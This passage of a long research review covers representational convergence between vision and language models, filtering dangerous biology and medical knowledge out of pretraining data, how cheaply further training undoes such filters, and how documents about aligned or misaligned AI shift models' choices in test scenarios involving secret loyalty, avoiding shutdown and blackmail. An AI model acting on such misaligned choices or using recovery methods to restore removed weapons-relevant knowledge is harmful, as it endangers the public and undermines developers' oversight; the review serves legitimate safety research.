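Better descriptions therefore barely helped. Wang and colleagues take the small overall gain from captions as a sign that the original speech already provides strong supervision. That is hard to accept for vocabulary, where both models did poorly. More likely, this type of model learns nouns slowly from any small corpus. In the *EgoBabyVLM* experiments, LLaVA scored only 56.0% on nouns even with well-matched captions, while CLIP+ scored 77.5%. The first model in *BabyVLM-V2* did much better on tasks that don't depend on object names, scoring 92.8% on matching visual details, so its poor vocabulary was not due to a general failure to learn from the video.

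A shortage of signal is harder to rule out as an explanation for the CLIP+ results. If 2.4% of BabyView's pairs match clearly, its training set contains only about 11,000 such pairs, compared with roughly 120,000 correct captions in the 75%-shuffled corpus. The experiment included no corpus between 75% and 100% shuffled, so it doesn't show whether CLIP+ could learn from so few good pairs, even with clear images.

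CVCL's trouble with colour and Frank and colleagues' comparison of web-trained and BabyView-trained vision models both suggest that visual representations are also part of the problem. Better methods for matching speech to video may therefore achieve little unless the vision model learns to represent what people are talking about.

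## Whether different corpora lead to the same representations

Models trained on web images usually score higher than models trained on children's video, but test scores don't show whether two models represent the same items in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models increasingly do. They propose that as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, they converge on one statistical model of the world, even if their objectives, corpora and kinds of data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and large models recover more and more of the world behind them.

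The argument is that a photograph of a red cup and a sentence about it can come from the same event, so models trained on either kind of data should tend to learn the same regularities. Each additional task or training item also rules out some representations that would otherwise have worked, leaving fewer that models could learn. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best of those that remain.

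Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another. They also found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representations of Wikipedia captions resemble a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. They cite a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a learned linear layer to join part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, though this worked better for early layers than for later ones. Early layers mostly detect edges, which a network can learn to do from almost any collection of photographs.

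### Two measures of agreement

Representational alignment is the extent to which two models treat the same items as similar. Huh and colleagues mainly measure it by mutual nearest neighbours. For each of n items, they find the k closest items in model A, N_A(i), and in model B, N_B(i), and average the overlap:

(1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use pairs of pictures and captions, giving the picture to the vision model and the caption to the language model.

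Suppose that each model places five items along a line, as in the table.

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest item in vision model | Nearest item in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2 | Wolf | Cat |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | 3 | 3 | Wolf | Dog |
| Bus | 10 | 10 | Lorry | Lorry |
| Lorry | 11 | 12 | Bus | Bus |

With k = 1, the nearest neighbour is the same in both models for the wolf, the bus and the lorry, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. With k = 2, every item has the same two nearest neighbours in both models (the dog's are the wolf and the cat), so the score is 1. Random pairing would give k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 for one neighbour and 0.5 for two.

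Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the items at once. If X and Y hold the two models' vectors, with one row per item and the average of each column subtracted,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged. With only one coordinate per item, it equals the squared correlation, which is 0.95 in the example. The wide gap between animals and vehicles, on which the models agree, outweighs their disagreement about the dog.

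### Web images and alignment with language models

Fan and colleagues used the Wikipedia test to compare their image-only models with two Llama-3.1 language models. Their smallest model was more aligned with the language models than DINOv2, which has the same architecture but was trained on LVD-142M. Increasing model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised alignment slightly, and increasing training from 2 to 8 billion examples raised it more. They conclude that vision models represent images in a more language-like way as they grow and train for longer, even without captions.

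The comparison with DINOv2 is fairly well controlled for amount of training, though DINOv2 finished at a higher resolution. It shows that changing the corpus still changes the representation, which we wouldn't expect if the two models had already converged. The web corpus may also suit the test, because MetaCLIP's list of entries comes largely from Wikipedia, as do the test pictures.

Longer training increased alignment without adding new images, so the result supports the idea that alignment grows with training, but not that a larger corpus causes it.

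### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, larger models represent each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few items, even unrelated representations have a high CKA. Second, larger models have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck.

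To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and turn the real score s into

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

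Applying this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this measure much less, since random pairing gives an overlap of only about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge in which items they place near each other, but not in their overall geometry. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because identical geometry guarantees the same neighbours but not the reverse.

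In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The average CKA of shuffled pairs is

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. With 100 effective dimensions each and 1,024 items, it is about 0.10. When researchers search over layers, the layers with the most effective dimensions largely set the threshold, even if the best real match lies elsewhere. If this threshold rises faster than the raw score as models grow, the corrected score falls.

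Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Best layers, raw | Best layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

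The evidence for convergence is fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The evidence also depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step in comparing the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models with vision models, the trend in CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in nearest neighbours fell from 0.84 to −0.92. So the local convergence that Gröger and colleagues found may also depend on choices that have little to do with what the models learned.

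### Coarse and fine agreement

The Wikipedia test has only 1,024 pairs, so an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, both models will match them with each other. With thousands of cars, the vision model might pick one in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

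| Neighbours compared | Overlap among 1,024 pairs | Overlap among 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection's size. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, so the overlap reflects broad categories rather than individual items. The "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction was similarly broad, since ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about 1%.

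Shi and colleagues object that the drop comes at least partly from the finer scale of the comparison. In their tests on up to 16,384 captioned photographs, each tenfold increase in the collection lowered the overlap by about 73% between vision and language models, 38% between pairs of vision models, and 2% between language models that differed only in their random starting points (calculated from the published slopes). Koepke and colleagues also say that larger collections test finer distinctions, so the objection is more a different reading of the same pattern than a rebuttal. In both sets of results, vision and language models overlap much less with each other at this finer scale than models of the same kind do.

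The disagreement might arise because short captions leave out things that the vision model represents. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length, but only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of CKA between vision models. A stricter measure, which compares the order of all the distances between items, was only 51–58% of its value between vision models. As in the example with five items, CKA mostly reflects the large divisions on which the models agree.

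They also checked whether alignment has kept rising in newer language models. Models that outperform the original study's strongest model on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic were not more aligned with the vision model DINOv2, although the earlier trend predicts that they would be. The trend partly continued when they measured performance with a test of everyday common sense. However, they used the same vision model throughout, and it may limit how far alignment can rise.

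A deeper problem is that pictures and words don't contain the same information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophical critique, points out that the theoretical argument for convergence assumes a one-to-one match between events in the world and observations of them, which would make co-occurrence statistics the same in every kind of data. In practice, one caption fits many pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, giving the example that touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

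### Higher scores without training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less similar to one another than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training on similar data made models alike. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and compared the models' activations with those of randomly initialised versions.

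| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less similar. They say this narrows the Platonic hypothesis but does not refute it.

With only 800 problems, the number of dimensions may inflate the CKA scores, but it can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be about 0.006 by chance. The text itself probably contributes, because an untrained network mixes random vectors for the words in a problem, so problems that share many words can end up close together whatever the vectors are. The problems also came from four benchmarks with different formats, which makes broad groups easy to form. A high score between language models therefore isn't enough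 to show that they learned the same thing about the world.

This objection is weaker for comparisons of vision and language models. A photograph and its caption share no words or pixels, so two untrained networks have no obvious way to represent them similarly. The hypothesis also predicts that similarity rises with capability, which a comparison of trained and untrained models doesn't test.

Usama and Chang also found that CKA was higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics problems showed the reverse. If models became alike by representing the world accurately, we would expect their representations to be more similar on the problems they get right.

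### The objective and the corpus

Two models can also differ because of how they learn. Shi and colleagues studied this in a small mathematical model in which two learners receive data from the same source but minimise different contrastive losses. With enough data, the learners ranked all the distances between items in the same order, but the distances themselves differed. More data couldn't remove this difference, because each loss has its own best solution. Each item therefore had the same nearest neighbours in both learners, but the overall geometry differed, as in the Aristotelian hypothesis.

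Models trained on the same data with the same objective may still learn representations with different geometry. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reconstruct their input. When two networks started from different random weights, the distances between their representations of the inputs never matched within the chosen tolerance, however many examples the networks were trained on. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the distances match. A low CKA between models trained on two corpora therefore doesn't show that the corpora caused the difference.

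Similarity may also depend on the images that researchers use to measure it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measures the similarity of every pair in a set of vision models on one dataset, repeats this on another, and correlates the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are most alike on photographs of objects, for example, also tend to be most alike on photographs of scenes. The paper attributes this consistency to the training objective. It compares models across test datasets, not training datasets, so the result doesn't show that the objective matters more than the corpus. It does suggest caution about conclusions based on a single set of Wikipedia pictures.

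Models can also be compared with the brain, which learns from different data and by different means. Huh and colleagues take the match between vision models and the brain as further support for convergence, but they also cite a 2022 study by Conwell and colleagues as showing that training data play a large role in that match. The size of that role probably varies with the method. Aw and colleagues found that switching to children's video barely affected how well one model predicted brain activity but had a larger effect on another.

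### A common world or shared data

Models may agree because they have learned structure that exists in the world or because their corpora overlap, and most of these experiments can't separate the two explanations. Web images and web text come from many of the same pages, and people decided what to photograph, what to write about and which categories to put in ImageNet. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect agreement on broad categories from overlapping internet data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a third possibility, that some of the apparent alignment reflects chance correlations.

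Some evidence suggests that overlap matters. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) that identified shared datasets and shared tasks as causes of similarity. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models are more alike for common words than for rare ones. Their results suggest that the error in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the error.

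This link with frequency fits both explanations. More examples give each model a better estimate of how a word relates to others, and if those relations reflect the world, the estimates should converge. But words common in one corpus are usually common in the other, often in the same contexts, so the models could be converging on the habits of people who write online.

An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would train models on corpora from different sources, such as head-camera video and web photographs. Splitting one web corpus in half isn't enough, because even with no images in common, the halves would show the same kinds of things in the same proportions, and both explanations would predict agreement. The architecture, the objective, the number of distinct images and the number of examples seen would be the same for both sources. Researchers would repeat the training at several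 model and corpus sizes and measure agreement on pictures from neither source, using both small and large neighbourhoods. Models trained on the same corpus from different random starting points would show the highest agreement to expect, and untrained models the lowest.

If the common world is responsible, the models from different sources should approach that highest level as they and their corpora grow. If shared data are responsible, a gap should remain at every size and shrink only when researchers mix images from one source into the other. However, the blur and narrow range of head-camera video could also cause a lasting gap. A simulated world would avoid this problem, because researchers could render equally clear images of the same objects for both corpora and vary only how often each object appears and what appears beside it.

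## Removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus

Some safety researchers want a model to learn less about a few subjects, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon, and to learn everything else as usual. Developers mostly deal with such knowledge after pretraining, either by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by using "unlearning" methods, which alter the network so that it does badly on the unwanted subject. These methods may suppress the knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, so a little more training brings them back.

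Removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. If developers filter out a dangerous subject before training, the model should never learn it, and an attacker would have to teach the model the facts instead of recovering them from its parameters. The model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training this takes.

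### A filter for dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with "biothreat proxy knowledge", their term for facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject and kept the 6,178 that passed further checks. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms.

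The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text. In the weak version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and put back those that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

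Both versions of the filter removed far more than the documents they targeted. In a test set, the term list caught 98% of relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share was probably higher on the web, where relevant documents are rarer. When the classifier was used in both phases with a threshold of 50% probability, the filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase.

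The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the text they removed, so each model still trained on 550 billion tokens. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests in the table. The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other test presents each option separately, and the researchers check which one the model assigns the highest probability. The general score averages four standard benchmarks.

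| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Terms | Terms (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Terms | Terms and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering reduced the model's score to chance when it judged each answer separately, but removed only about half of the model's advantage over guessing on multiple choice. Some of the remaining advantage may come from cues in the answer options that the researchers failed to screen out. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one benchmark, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

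Even the unfiltered model had learned little biology. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much knowledge the filter would keep out of a model trained for much longer.

### Comparison with post-training safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that its activations on unwanted text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. Before any tampering, the two performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better when the model judged each answer separately.

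Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject. The researchers then trained the models on papers about that subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards.

This is still a small amount of training, about 0.06% of what the model had in pretraining. A later study of protein models estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be harder to get than computing time, since the biology papers they used belong to a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. They acknowledge that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

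A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and they tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination held up when the models were trained further and then given the abstract along with the questions.

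O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is less reassuring if the passage is hard for a novice to understand. But the model's ability to use material it is given, though a weakness, could also help a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

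### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter medical content out of pretraining data token by token. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the field closest to it. For example, a news story about a museum might include the clause "surgeons set the curator's wrist with a metal plate". A medical filter that works on whole documents must either discard the story or keep the clause, while theirs removes only the clause.

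Their simpler method leaves the text intact but excludes the flagged tokens from the loss,

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the clause about the wrist, but training never rewards it for predicting those words. A stricter method, called removal, also replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them either.

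Rathi and Radford compare filters by a slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than filtered ones as they grew.

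The larger figure is probably an extrapolation. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, and the largest used only about 870 times as much computation (assuming that training text grew in proportion to model size, as the method implies). A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model trained with much less computation than any in the series.

Other tests confirm a substantial loss of knowledge. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but they did not do noticeably worse on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. After token filtering, the model answered common health questions correctly only a tenth or a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures).

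*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on other subjects. Rathi and Radford still warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses or from examples in its prompt.

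### Protein models trained without viruses

Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as BERT learned from text, by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. Biologists use them to predict how a protein folds or how a mutation will affect it. Developers usually release such models openly, and some have filtered their training data as a precaution. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes, and the data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

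In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering. They trained versions of an existing model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens, with or without viral proteins.

The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral sequences at every model size, and the gap grew with model size. They were clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations only at the two largest sizes. The researchers scored these predictions by their rank correlation with measured effects.

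| Gain in correlation from 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Unfiltered | Without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Greater size helped the filtered model as much as the unfiltered one on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones. When predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

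The effect varied widely between viruses. One family accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to fill in viral sequences, while performance on mutations fell almost not at all for several others. Filters also tended to affect only the families they removed. In models with 650 million parameters, excluding only viruses that infect humans raised the loss on viral sequences by 0.102. Excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 42 times as much data but raised the loss by only 0.161.

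The effects of filtering did not last once the researchers trained the models on the missing sequences. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart on viral sequences after at most 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which would cost less than $80. Its performance on mutations recovered sooner. In the 650-million-parameter models, this training slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins but improved performance on viral ones by much more.

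Poor labelling can't explain this result. Databases record which proteins come from viruses, so Maiwald and colleagues could separate the data much more cleanly than a filter can separate topics in web text. The cost of recovery is close to the estimate for the language model, but the second obstacle doesn't apply here because most of the relevant sequences are public. The researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training ended.

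### What counts as recovery

Estimates of tamper resistance differ greatly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters and counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed to match the unfiltered one. The last column of the table comes from dividing the published figures.

| Model | Test of recovery | Further training | Share of pretraining tokens |
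|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 6.9B parameters, documents filtered (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology questions | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Language, 1B, documents filtered (Glarou and Jaggi) | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Language, 1B, tokens removed (Glarou and Jaggi) | Loss on medical papers | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Protein, 3B (Maiwald and colleagues) | Loss on viral sequences | Up to 1.4 billion | Under 0.5% |

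The token counts in the two language experiments differ by a factor of about 3,000. Model size and subject account for some of this difference, but the choice of test probably matters more. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, possibly from a small sample, but it needs the facts themselves to answer questions. A low loss therefore doesn't show that an attacker has recovered a useful ability.

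The effect of scale also differed between the studies. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer recovery tokens as a share of their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the difference arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, which makes the same number of recovery tokens a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of recovery tokens also rose with size in the protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number fell slightly with model size under document filtering, from 0.13 to 0.10 million, and rose under token removal, from 0.16 to 0.23 million.

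Comparisons with unlearning also depend on the starting model. Rathi and Radford tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's representations of unwanted text towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much further training to undo as RMU, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose corpus they had already filtered, which raised its resistance by about half.

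Their own method, DETER, did much better. It also filters the corpus, but once every 50 training steps it takes a step that increases the model's loss on some of the removed documents. Recovering the removed knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

### Knowledge that remains and knowledge that goes too far

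A model can learn about a subject from text on other subjects, much as Karkada and colleagues' word embeddings recovered the order of the months from other words. When Roland and colleagues removed all children's stories on one theme from the training data, the model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through its training. Most of what a model needs to learn to predict a story about a deadline is also in stories about other things.

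Proteins share structure as well. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original deficit on viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead.

Classifiers also make errors. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their filter's labels at random and found that even a slight increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious. Larger models trained this way lost most of their medical ability and still learned other subjects, but their general performance fell somewhat.

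Filtering out one subject harms a model's performance on closely related subjects more than on distant ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, removing medical text, whether by document or by token, raised the loss on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones and hardly changed it on other subjects. Losing the medical knowledge is also an obvious drawback, since a model without it can't help a doctor. Real dual-use knowledge poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because research on vaccines overlaps with research on weapons.

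Roland and colleagues try to avoid this choice by giving a network small extra modules, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. The developer can then switch the module off for most users and leave it on for trusted ones. In a model with 800 million parameters and four such subjects, this worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each group of users, with a fifth of the training compute. It also worked better than filtering when some of the sensitive text was unlabeled. But anyone who downloads the complete network also gets the modules, so a developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the weights.

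The ability to remove a subject from a corpus also gives power to whoever chooses the subject. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that keyword filters could erase particular historical events from a model, and that classifiers could remove whole viewpoints. A government that filters or manipulates public text could influence models whose developers don't know about the change.

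### Facts and behaviour

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge still has to respond sensibly to requests for it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and still answered other requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

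They suggest that the successful model had learned to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This is enough for a blanket refusal but not for finer distinctions. The filtered models had difficulty telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for the two.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. To test this, they attacked 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered models were only slightly harder to corrupt through further training. When the prompt contained examples of a model complying with harmful requests, the filtered models were more likely to comply than the unfiltered ones. Larger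 models might behave differently, but a model needs no specialist knowledge to imitate examples in its prompt.

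## What text about AI and toxic text teach a model

Web text contains many descriptions of how AI systems behave, including research on deceptive models and fiction about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A language model learns to predict this text, and developers later prompt it to act as an AI assistant. If the AIs in its corpus mostly lie and seize power, the model might predict that an assistant would too. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where a "misaligned" AI is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

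### Four models with different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by varying only the text about AI in the corpus. To score misalignment, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

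The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action when prompted to answer as an AI assistant. The researchers averaged it over eight prompt formats and both orders of the two answers.

Several other language models then wrote about 5,600 documents for each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles and similar sources. An AI takes the aligned action in about half of these documents and the misaligned one in the rest. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures and film plots, and they explain why the AI avoided the alternative. The 1,503 questions from textbooks had no matching documents.

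All four models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of them, the added documents made up about 1% of the text. For a third, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the documents or tokens in the main phase of pretraining because they were about AI or hostile non-human minds.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Misalignment, article questions | Misalignment, textbook questions |
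|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect. Documents about misaligned AI raised the score by 6 points on the questions they covered but did not raise it on the others.

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 45% doesn't show that ordinary web text leads a model to predict misbehaviour. The model may have learned little about which action an AI would choose. The filtered model scored 14 to 18 points lower, which is better evidence that web text does some harm. But the blocklist removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as hostile text, so the comparison can't show which kind was responsible. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, because of the cost.

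### What survived post-training

The benefit of the added documents lasted after all four models went through the same post-training, which included 150,000 conversations about safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text scored 34%, and the one trained on documents about aligned AI scored 9%.

The harm from the documents about misaligned AI did not last through post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on them scored lower for misalignment than the one trained on ordinary web text, though still higher than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

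Some models trained on the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as many of these tokens as models that trained on them throughout. After post-training, the late-trained model whose documents described aligned AI scored 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing model on the documents late instead of starting over. Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. When they were present throughout pretraining, scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points.

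### A disposition or a resemblance to the documents

The textbook questions are a first check on whether the model had only learned the answers to particular questions. Its score fell by 34 points on them, almost as much as on the questions that had matching documents. But one language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same risks. The aligned actions probably have a lot in common, such as telling the truth and deferring to people. A model could learn to pick actions that sound like this without becoming more likely to take them in a real task.

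OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated the experiment with tests that were less like the documents. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, trained another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, without safety training.

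| Tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' questions | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, with smaller gaps than in the original |
| Seven tests of chat behaviour | Both kinds of document as good as or better than none, and similar to each other on five tests |
| Tests in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

Only the result closest to the documents' content replicated. In the chat tests, the copy trained on misaligned documents was less likely to blackmail someone than the third copy, although the copy trained on aligned documents was even less likely to. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents scored best.

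This result is hard to explain if a model simply imitates the AIs described in its training data. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make the model more sensitive to the ways an AI can go wrong, which may help it learn good behaviour later. The documents might also make a model better at detecting when it is being tested. The experiment used only 340 million tokens of each kind, so a larger or better dataset might have a wider effect.

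Anthropic has had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude why*, the company reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of the model's values) and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material. This suggests that explaining principles may generalise better than describing particular choices, though the two companies' models and training differ in many other ways.

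### How easily examples override documents

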